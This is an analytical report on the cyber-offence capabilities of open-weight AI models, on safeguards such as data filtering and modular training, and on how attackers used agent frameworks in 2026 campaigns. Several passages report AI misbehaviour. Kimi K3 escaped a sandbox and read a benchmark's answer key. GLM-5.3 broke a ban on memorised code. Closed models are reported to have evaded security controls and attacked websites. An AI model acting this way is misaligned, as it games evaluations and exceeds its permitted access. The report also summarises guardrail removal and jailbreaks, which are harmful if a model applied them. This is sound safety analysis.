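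In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical.

In a test closer to a real attack, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 access to Firefox's security fixes, which Mozilla publishes in public code before the finished update reaches users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Each took between 12 and 48 hours to build, according to a Russian-language report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch had spent around $100,000.

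### What a lag of four to seven months means

How much less an open-weight model can do than the best closed models depends on both its lag in months and how fast closed models are improving. Suppose the length of task the best closed models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4.7 months. An open-weight model *L* months behind could then complete tasks 2^(−*L*/4.7) times as long, or about 55% as long for a lag of four months and 36% for seven. When closed models can complete a 20-hour task, open-weight models could complete one of about 11 hours with a four-month lag, or 7 hours with a seven-month lag.

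If task length doubled only once a year, the same lags would leave open-weight models at 79% and 67%. So the lag can stay constant, or even shrink, while the difference in ability grows.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, the first one to finish The Last Ones should do so between August and November 2026.

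Kimi K3 managed it slightly early, as Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. However, it finished the range only once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but on a defended network the nine failures could alert the defenders.

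In August, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 roughly matched the closed model Mythos Preview at writing exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but NIST's estimate of a four-month lag is consistent with these dates. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of 100 tasks that neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 could do.

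The forecast was therefore fairly accurate on two specific tests, but neither shows that an open-weight model equalled Mythos Preview overall. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has made a similar forecast. Based on a lag of four to six months, he predicted that open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's would probably arrive during 2027.

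### Kimi K3's exit from a test environment

In early August, the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model off the internet, during a test of its defensive skills. Instead of solving the task, Kimi K3 downloaded the benchmark's answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub and read the solution, according to The Next Web (2026).

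A configuration mistake had left the sandbox's internet access open, and Kimi K3 got out without hacking anyone. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* described this as an escape from an environment developed by the UK's AISI, which wrote the underlying benchmark software, but Frontier Security ran the test. The researchers warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut.

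The incident is little evidence of how well Kimi K3 can attack a network. It matters more for the reliability of the scores, because a tester who had checked only the final answer would have credited the model with a skill it had not used. GLM-5.3 raised a similar problem by repeatedly reproducing memorised code to reach correct answers, even though Irregular had explicitly prohibited this. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so these scoring errors don't necessarily make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

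### The cost of running very large models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte each, the weights need 2.8 terabytes of fast memory when the model runs. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so holding the weights would take about 20 H200s. Compressing each weight to half a byte would halve that number, but the model would still be far too large for a home computer. CAISI ran the earlier GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with H200s and newer chips.

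This limits who can run the largest models privately, but using them through a hosting company is cheap. AISI calculated that a full 100-million-token run on its range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal who wants to avoid a host's oversight has to buy or rent the machines.

Smaller models weaken this barrier over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. That finding concerned general capability, but if it also held for cyber tasks, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would run on a good gaming computer by about April 2027.

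### Why both sides cite the short lag

People who want restrictions see a short lag as a reason to act quickly. Once a closed model shows a dangerous capability, an open-weight model may have it within months, and nobody can withdraw that model after its weights are public. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this view, even a few extra months are valuable.

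Opponents of restrictions, by contrast, argue that if developers catch up this quickly, blocking one release achieves little, because another developer will soon publish a model that is just as good. In their view, a rule would permanently burden people who use open-weight models and gain only a short delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observed that the release of GLM-5.3 supported both sides' arguments.

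The lag measures how fast open-weight developers catch up when they are free to publish, not how long a limit on release would delay anyone. That delay could last as long as the limit if every capable developer obeyed it, but there might be almost no delay if only American developers did, since GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came from Chinese companies.

The value of a delay also depends on how defenders use it. Haigh advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to replace internet-facing systems they can't patch or monitor. A company that needs four months to replace an old system would benefit greatly from a four-month delay if it started immediately, but hardly at all if it waited for the first attack.

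## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Trained refusals offer little protection once the weights are public, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. However, their best evidence concerns biology and comes from models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so it is probably much harder to keep out.

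### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training usually comes late in a model's training, after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about malware and hacking. It mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that refusals and filters leave the knowledge stored in the model untouched. Someone who removes the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

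Safeguards can be removed from open-weight models very quickly. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published a test of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that the safeguards were removed within minutes, and that both models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal credit card data. The test showed that the altered models would answer such requests, but not that their answers would work.

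Many people don't have to remove the refusals themselves, because others share altered copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000. These figures count listings and don't measure how many people use the models or for what. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that altered open-weight models had almost no safeguards left in a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism. An altered copy could also contain a hidden backdoor.

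British and American government tests of Kimi K3 showed that some models hardly need altering to be misused. The security company Mindgard got an earlier Kimi model to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons without changing its weights, although this took a week.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". UK AISI says users can trivially disable filters that developers publish alongside a model. But it adds that companies can build these filters into their own products, and that they still help to prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. This seems right for accidents but is less convincing for deliberate misuse, since an unsophisticated person can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

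### What hosted safeguards can and can't do

People misuse closed models too, despite the filters and account bans that hosting makes possible. Anthropic says it is hard to make refusals and filters robust without making the model worse at harmless requests.

A fair comparison of open and closed models has to account for jailbreaking. When OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss, they compared it with a version of the closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. They made the cautious assumption that attackers can get past a closed model's refusals.

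Hosting a model also doesn't guarantee that its developer controls it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, according to an article on Chinese models by the reporters Ding and Anderson.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to train a model so that further training can't easily bring back harmful behaviour. One method, circuit breaking, uses a set of harmless examples and a set of harmful ones. Training preserves the model's internal activity on the harmless examples and pushes it in an unrelated direction on the harmful ones, which is meant to scramble the information the model would need to answer. Researchers can combine this with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the model's internal activity to provoke harmful answers, then train the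 model not to give them.

These defences haven't lasted long against fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo existing techniques. In each step, the training program processes a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights. The researchers left one prominent method out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

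Most of the detailed results in *Deep Ignorance* concern biology, but there is some evidence that the same weakness applies to cybersecurity. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, which tries to make a finished model unlearn a subject, on four subjects including cybersecurity. After malicious fine-tuning, the model performed nearly as well as one that had never unlearned anything, because the method had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

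Hacking poses another problem for circuit breaking, because the developer has to sort the training examples into harmful and harmless sets. Working out why a program crashes on an unusual input could belong in either set, since programmers do it to fix flaws and attackers do it to exploit them.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues got much better results by removing dangerous material from the data before training. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach the model rather than uncover what it already knows.

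The researchers, who came from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, chose knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program compared every document with a list of biological terms. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage.
2. For documents with two or more terms on the list, a small language model judged whether the content was actually dangerous. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents.

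Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model has knowledge relevant to weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after training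 could withstand.

This is the strongest published result for a safeguard that survives release, but the 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the models, so an attacker with more text and money could go further. The models were also deliberately weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got about half of the multiple-choice questions right (guessing would get a quarter), and they did not turn the models into chatbots.

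More seriously, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the request or found with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two defences worked better together. But an attack that used both fine-tuning and outside information defeated both defences, even when they were combined.

Partial filtering of training data may also achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss. It found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut.

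### Can developers filter out hacking?

Filtering is relatively easy in biology. A document about making a virus more infectious contains words that rarely appear in a cookery blog or a contract, so a word list can find it. A list for hacking would have to include words such as "password", "memory" and "injection", which are common in ordinary programming text. A filter strict enough to catch everything useful to an attacker would probably make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

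Hacking also depends less on particular facts. An attacker reads code, guesses what its author overlooked, tries something and learns from the error message. A model gets better at most of this by learning to debug. Facts missing from the training data are often easy to supply later. Filtering that data would not have kept GLM-5.3 from reading the published security fixes that it used against Firefox.

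Still, hacking ability differs from programming ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers won't learn much about exploits if the other model refuses to write them. If so, a lack of specialised examples can hold back even a model that programs well.

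But such a gap may not last long, since Z.ai needed only post-training to make GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Few criminals have Z.ai's staff and computing power, but a government's hackers might. They could take a public model whose developer had left the relevant examples out of its training and train it on their own.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Two Chinese companies tried to reduce their models' offensive cyber ability in late 2026, around the time China's government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully.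 It kept the general coding material.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score and still beat its predecessor. This is the most direct evidence so far about filtering for hacking in a very large model, and the effect is small compared with the results in biology. However, few of the test's tasks can have been too hard for the unfiltered version, since it scored about 90%. The measures might make a bigger difference on harder attacks.

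Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a fairly weak promise, because it allows the company to publish a model almost as capable as the best closed one, and the limit rises as closed models improve.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. According to The Straits Times' version of the story, Tencent excluded material on exploit development, penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). Many attacks also begin with finding flaws, so Hy4 may still help an attacker until they need a working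 exploit.

The evidence for both reductions comes from the companies themselves. Nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results when it announced them. Tencent relied on its own security specialists, who found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. It promised to publish a safety report with the weights. Tencent had already published the weights of a Hy4 preview, and changes to the November version can't affect those.

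Outside testers could check part of this. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 within weeks of its launch, and they could run the same tests on its successor. But they would also need Moonshot's unfiltered version to confirm how much the filtering changed.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. Alibaba took a more certain approach with the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model by not publishing the weights.

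### Modular training

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants to give hospitals or network defenders the knowledge it removed has to train a second model. In July 2026, AE Studio and Anthropic published a possible solution called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM).

For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. Training on ordinary text updates the model's general weights as usual, while training on virology text updates the virology module and leaves the general weights mostly or entirely frozen. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete without retraining the rest of the model. Because each module can be kept or deleted, a single training run with four modules provides 16 possible versions of the model.

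An open-weight developer could delete the cybersecurity module before publishing the weights and offer the complete model only to vetted users on its own servers. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

In one of their main experiments, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus roughly 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and specialised code. Averaged over the combinations they tested, deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. Deletion also held up under malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

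In another experiment, they trained seven GRAM models of between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model of the same size needed to predict text equally well, so 0.5 means it matched an ordinary model halfway through training. After the researchers deleted the virology module, larger models fell further behind their ordinary counterparts on virology, and fine-tuning recovered less of the loss. But larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones in absolute terms, so a very large model might remain dangerous even if deletion removes a greater share of what it could have learned.

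The experiments measured how well a model predicts text about cybersecurity, not whether it can break into anything. A model could become worse at predicting security articles and still find software flaws through its general knowledge of code. Anthropic acknowledges that filtering and GRAM share this problem, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The largest model tested was about 560 times smaller than Kimi K3, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

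GRAM has one advantage that could matter for hacking, where documents are difficult to label. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did. But they removed labels without regard to content, whereas in practice the documents most likely to have missing or wrong labels are borderline ones, such as a debugging guide that also explains how to exploit the bug. Roland and colleagues list this kind of non-random error as an open question.

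### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't be sure its safeguards will last can try to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests, which is little use for predicting what an altered copy could do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role and used its own training system to reduce its open-weight model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities. It also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology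 and, separately, in hacking. The hacking training used competition problems, and the researchers then tested the model on harder problems and on five simulated networks.

Overall, the altered models performed worse than o3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, the altered gpt-oss matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" threshold in either biology or cybersecurity. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

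OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and also judged the test, so outside confirmation would be useful. But it fine-tuned only its own model for harm, not the competing open-weight models, which probably made the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. The harder problem is that attackers can apply future training methods to weights that are already public, so a worst-case test can only estimate the worst case at the time it is run.

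No developer appears to have published an equally thorough test of the much more capable open-weight models of 2026. Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights. Moonshot and Tencent changed what their models learned. Government institutes and security companies tested several models, but mostly as released. Such tests can miss a lot because an attacker can retrain a model before using it.

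To run an equivalent of OpenAI's test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, testers would train the filtered model on hacking exercises, then measure how much of the missing 9.5 percentage points came back and how much the training cost. The filtering would stop only casual misuse if a few thousand dollars restored all of the missing points, but if it took millions, most criminals would probably find another model.

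## What have attackers done with open-weight models?

Attackers have used open-weight models to write exploits, to generate commands for malware and, in 2026, to do much of the work in large intrusions. The largest campaign that researchers have tied to an open-weight model ran mainly on DeepSeek and targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. But attackers have done similar things with closed models. It is also rarely clear whether attackers who used open-weight models ran them on their own machines, where no company could watch or ban them, or through an online service.

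### Malware

Until recently, attackers mostly used AI for preparation, such as fixing code, researching vulnerabilities and writing phishing emails, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. Both open-weight and closed models can help a person write malware. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, found that a Chinese group it calls Grimfengxi had used DeepSeek to write exploit code, NDTV reported in August 2026. Another attacker used Claude Opus and the coding tool Cursor to write, test and refine a toolkit for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, according to Arete's *Threat Actors Leverage AI for EDR Evasion*. *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026), which appears to describe the same toolkit, found that AI sped up development and testing but that people still directed the operation.

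Criminals also sell models to one another, or at least claim to. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives the example of Xanthorox AI, which was advertised on darknet forums in early 2025 as a system built for hacking that runs on private infrastructure. An advertisement on a criminal forum is poor evidence of what a product can do or which model it uses, since a seller can rename somebody else's model.

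Some malware calls a model while it runs. Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported an early case, LameHug, in July 2025, and researchers linked it to the Russian hacking group APT28. LameHug carried task descriptions in ordinary language instead of finished attack commands. It sent them to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which turned them into commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) explains that a security program scanning the file would therefore have found no malicious code. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive" and saw it as a trial. People had scripted the sequence of events, and the model only filled in small steps.

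LameHug accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, and Hugging Face had the ability to block its requests. The attackers therefore gave up the main protection that open weights could have offered them.

A month later, the security company ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, running locally, to write its scripts. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their academic prototype. It showed that such ransomware was possible, but not that criminals were using it.

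Researchers built a self-replicating worm in 2026 that runs entirely on local open-weight models, according to a headline that Mondaq listed in June. Most of the attacks that security companies recorded that year used a different design. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a campaign in which the model worked from the attackers' side and sent ordinary commands to a small program without AI on the victim's machine. This design is probably more practical, because a capable model is too large to hide on an office computer and repeated calls from a victim's network to an AI service might attract attention.

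### ARTEX and the Vapor Panda campaign

Many of the intrusions reported in the autumn of 2026 involved ARTEX, an agent framework (software that gives a model tools and memory so it can carry out multi-step tasks). A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 for penetration testing. It has no model of its own. Users can connect it to closed models such as Claude and GPT, or to others such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

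Once the user sets a goal, a main agent hands work to planner agents, which divide it into tasks, and to worker agents, which carry out the tasks. All the agents record their findings in a shared store. If one way into a network fails, they can use those findings to try another.

The security company CrowdStrike has followed a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, since 2021. On 17 October, the group began using ARTEX, mostly with DeepSeek and partly with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Over 11 days, a single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) lists among the targets foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and the presidency and prime minister's office of one European country. The group also targeted 19 American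 organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy, and it broke into telecoms companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines.

A person remained in charge throughout. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points. But the agents worked much faster than a person could. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, told the news site CyberScoop that a person typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

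Most of the techniques were familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave an agent a 2022 file containing keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent used them to read staff email, where it found more access details. It then reached the internal network using another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. A skilled attacker with the same leaked material could have done this without AI, though probably not against hundreds of organisations at once.

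### Why CrowdStrike gave two counts of victims

Accounts of this campaign give the number of victims as either nine or about 140. Both figures come from CrowdStrike but measure different things.

The figure of more than 200 covers every organisation the group targeted, whether or not it got in. In its report of 29 October, CrowdStrike confirmed "post-exploitation activity" at nine of them, meaning it had established what the attackers did after breaking in, such as installing a backdoor (a hidden way to return). CrowdStrike then told CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 organisations, roughly 70% of the targets. The Vanguard USA explains that the 140 include both confirmed break-ins and cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

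So nine is a minimum, because it leaves out every case that CrowdStrike could not confirm, and 140 is an estimate that may include some failed attacks. The 140 may also include organisations where the attackers got in but did little, and these would not be counted among the nine.

### Other intrusions with AI agents

TeamT5 had already found DeepSeek in Chinese state-linked operations by August. It had obtained scripts and logs from several groups. One, Teleboyi, used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains. Another, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 said that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started handing routine tasks to AI. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the groups may have been expanding for other reasons when they adopted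 it.

On 21 October, Microsoft attributed another ARTEX campaign to a Chinese state-aligned group it calls Storm-0940. The group had broken into ConnectWise, which provides IT management software, and then tried to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. In several attacks, it gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). However, Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed. The group got in with stolen credentials, while more than 151,000 automated password guesses produced no successful logins, as Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reported.

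Kaspersky described a smaller campaign in November, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers, who probably spoke Chinese, used a different open-source framework called CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around, and then did nothing for two weeks. Once deployed, the agent took three to four days to gain control of the administrator accounts for the whole network. During one period of less than an hour, it moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database.

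Criminals use these frameworks too. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that one attacker combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code to attack three South Korean banks, exposing the personal data of about 67,000 people. Separately, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

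CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, because security companies learned during those weeks to recognize the traces ARTEX leaves.

### Misuse of closed models

Attackers achieved a comparable level of automation with a closed model a year earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's report by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic banned the accounts when it noticed, but the attacks had already begun.

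Other groups have misused closed models since. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move around inside the network of a Taiwanese technology company. The security company CyCraft found a small Chinese business that used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, to help it read an employee's stolen Signal messages. (These are cases of people misusing a model, unlike the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test.)

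In September 2026, the British defence think tank RUSI judged that most documented criminal activity had so far used closed models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) cites reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, among other evidence. But these companies run closed models and look for misuse on their own servers, so their reports contain many closed-model cases. DeepSeek may have seen just as much misuse of its service without publishing anything about it.

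RUSI also wrote before the main ARTEX disclosures. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX systems, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributed this to their mix of capability, fairly low cost and lack of visible safeguards. The finding covers only one framework, written by a Chinese developer and popular with Chinese groups, so it doesn't show which models attackers use in general. RUSI was probably right about the public record in September. No similar count appears to include the autumn.

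### Did the attackers run the models themselves?

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also sells access to its models online, as do other companies that host them. A report that an attacker used DeepSeek therefore doesn't show where the model ran.

| Case | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | Hugging Face's service |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude, closed | Anthropic's servers |
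| South Korean banks, 2026 | Claude Code with ARTEX | Not established |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Not publicly identified | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek, open-weight, plus an unidentified commercial model | Not established |
| Educational institutions, reported in November 2026 | Not publicly identified | Possibly the attackers' server |

Vapor Panda may have lowered its costs by running models on its own systems, and may also have paid for subscriptions to other advanced models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. In the Kaspersky case, Help Net Security writes that the model ran on the attackers' server. Taken literally, this means the attackers hosted the model themselves, but people often describe a framework and the model behind it as one thing, so the server may have run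 only the framework.

An intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry raises the same problem. The operator installed Hermes, an open-source AI assistant, on a rented server and turned off human approval for risky commands. The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026) points out that no vendor was watching and there was no account to ban. This is true of Hermes itself, but an assistant on one server can send its requests to a model on another, and the company hosting that model might have an account to ban.

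Attackers can also steal access to a model. Amazon found that ARTEX agents had spent about a month collecting API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, from poorly protected AI applications. The agents used the stolen keys to pay for the model that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The model's provider does have logs in this case, but they record the use under the account of the customer whose key was stolen.

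Attackers can also reduce the cost of self-hosting by stealing access to a victim's machines instead of buying the expensive hardware that a large open-weight model requires. Amazon's decoy servers, which imitate vulnerable software, recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reported that the attackers apparently wanted cloud credentials above all, and also wanted to run their own AI at their victims' expense.

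If most of these attackers used a hosted service, published weights did little to protect them from detection, because the company running the service could have seen their requests and acted. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, attributes DeepSeek's popularity among Chinese hackers to its power and "very low cyber guardrails". A closed model with equally weak safeguards might have been just as attractive. But TeamT5 also says hackers like being able to customise DeepSeek, which is an advantage of open weights. Open weights would also let them keep using the model if DeepSeek started banning them.

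### Would another model have served?

Another model could have done the same work in most of these cases. ARTEX accepts models from many companies, and GTG-1002 and Slime22 both used Claude. Some attackers combine open and closed products. Deepwatch, a security company, described a campaign against Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. This doesn't prove that a Claude model was involved, since users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. The same doubt applies to the attack on the South Korean banks.

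Li said that Chinese hackers want Western models but have to work much harder to get past the models' safeguards. Hackers who switched would also risk losing their accounts in the middle of an operation.

Price can also affect how many targets an attacker pursues. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens. In AISI's July tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus. At those rates, the intrusion would cost about $17 with DeepSeek and $1,190 with Opus. If all 200 targets had needed as many tokens, which is unlikely, the totals would be roughly $3,300 and $238,000. These estimates are rough because input and output tokens are priced differently and Vapor Panda may have used a cheaper DeepSeek model. A government could easily afford either amount, but a small criminal group might not attempt 200 targets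 at the higher price.

Attackers don't seem to have needed the most capable open-weight models. As of August, TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3, which its researchers thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Even the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in UK AISI's tests, and DeepSeek's were not the best. Vapor Panda was therefore probably using a weaker model than paying customers of Anthropic or OpenAI could use. The group still got into government networks because some of them had old keys and unpatched software.

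### How much the framework and the operator contributed

DeepSeek V4 Pro had been public since at least May 2026, but most of the large campaigns became known after the release of the ARTEX framework in July. This suggests that ARTEX made a considerable difference. It supplied the planning, tools and memory that an attacker would otherwise have had to build. The timing isn't conclusive, because models also improved over the summer.

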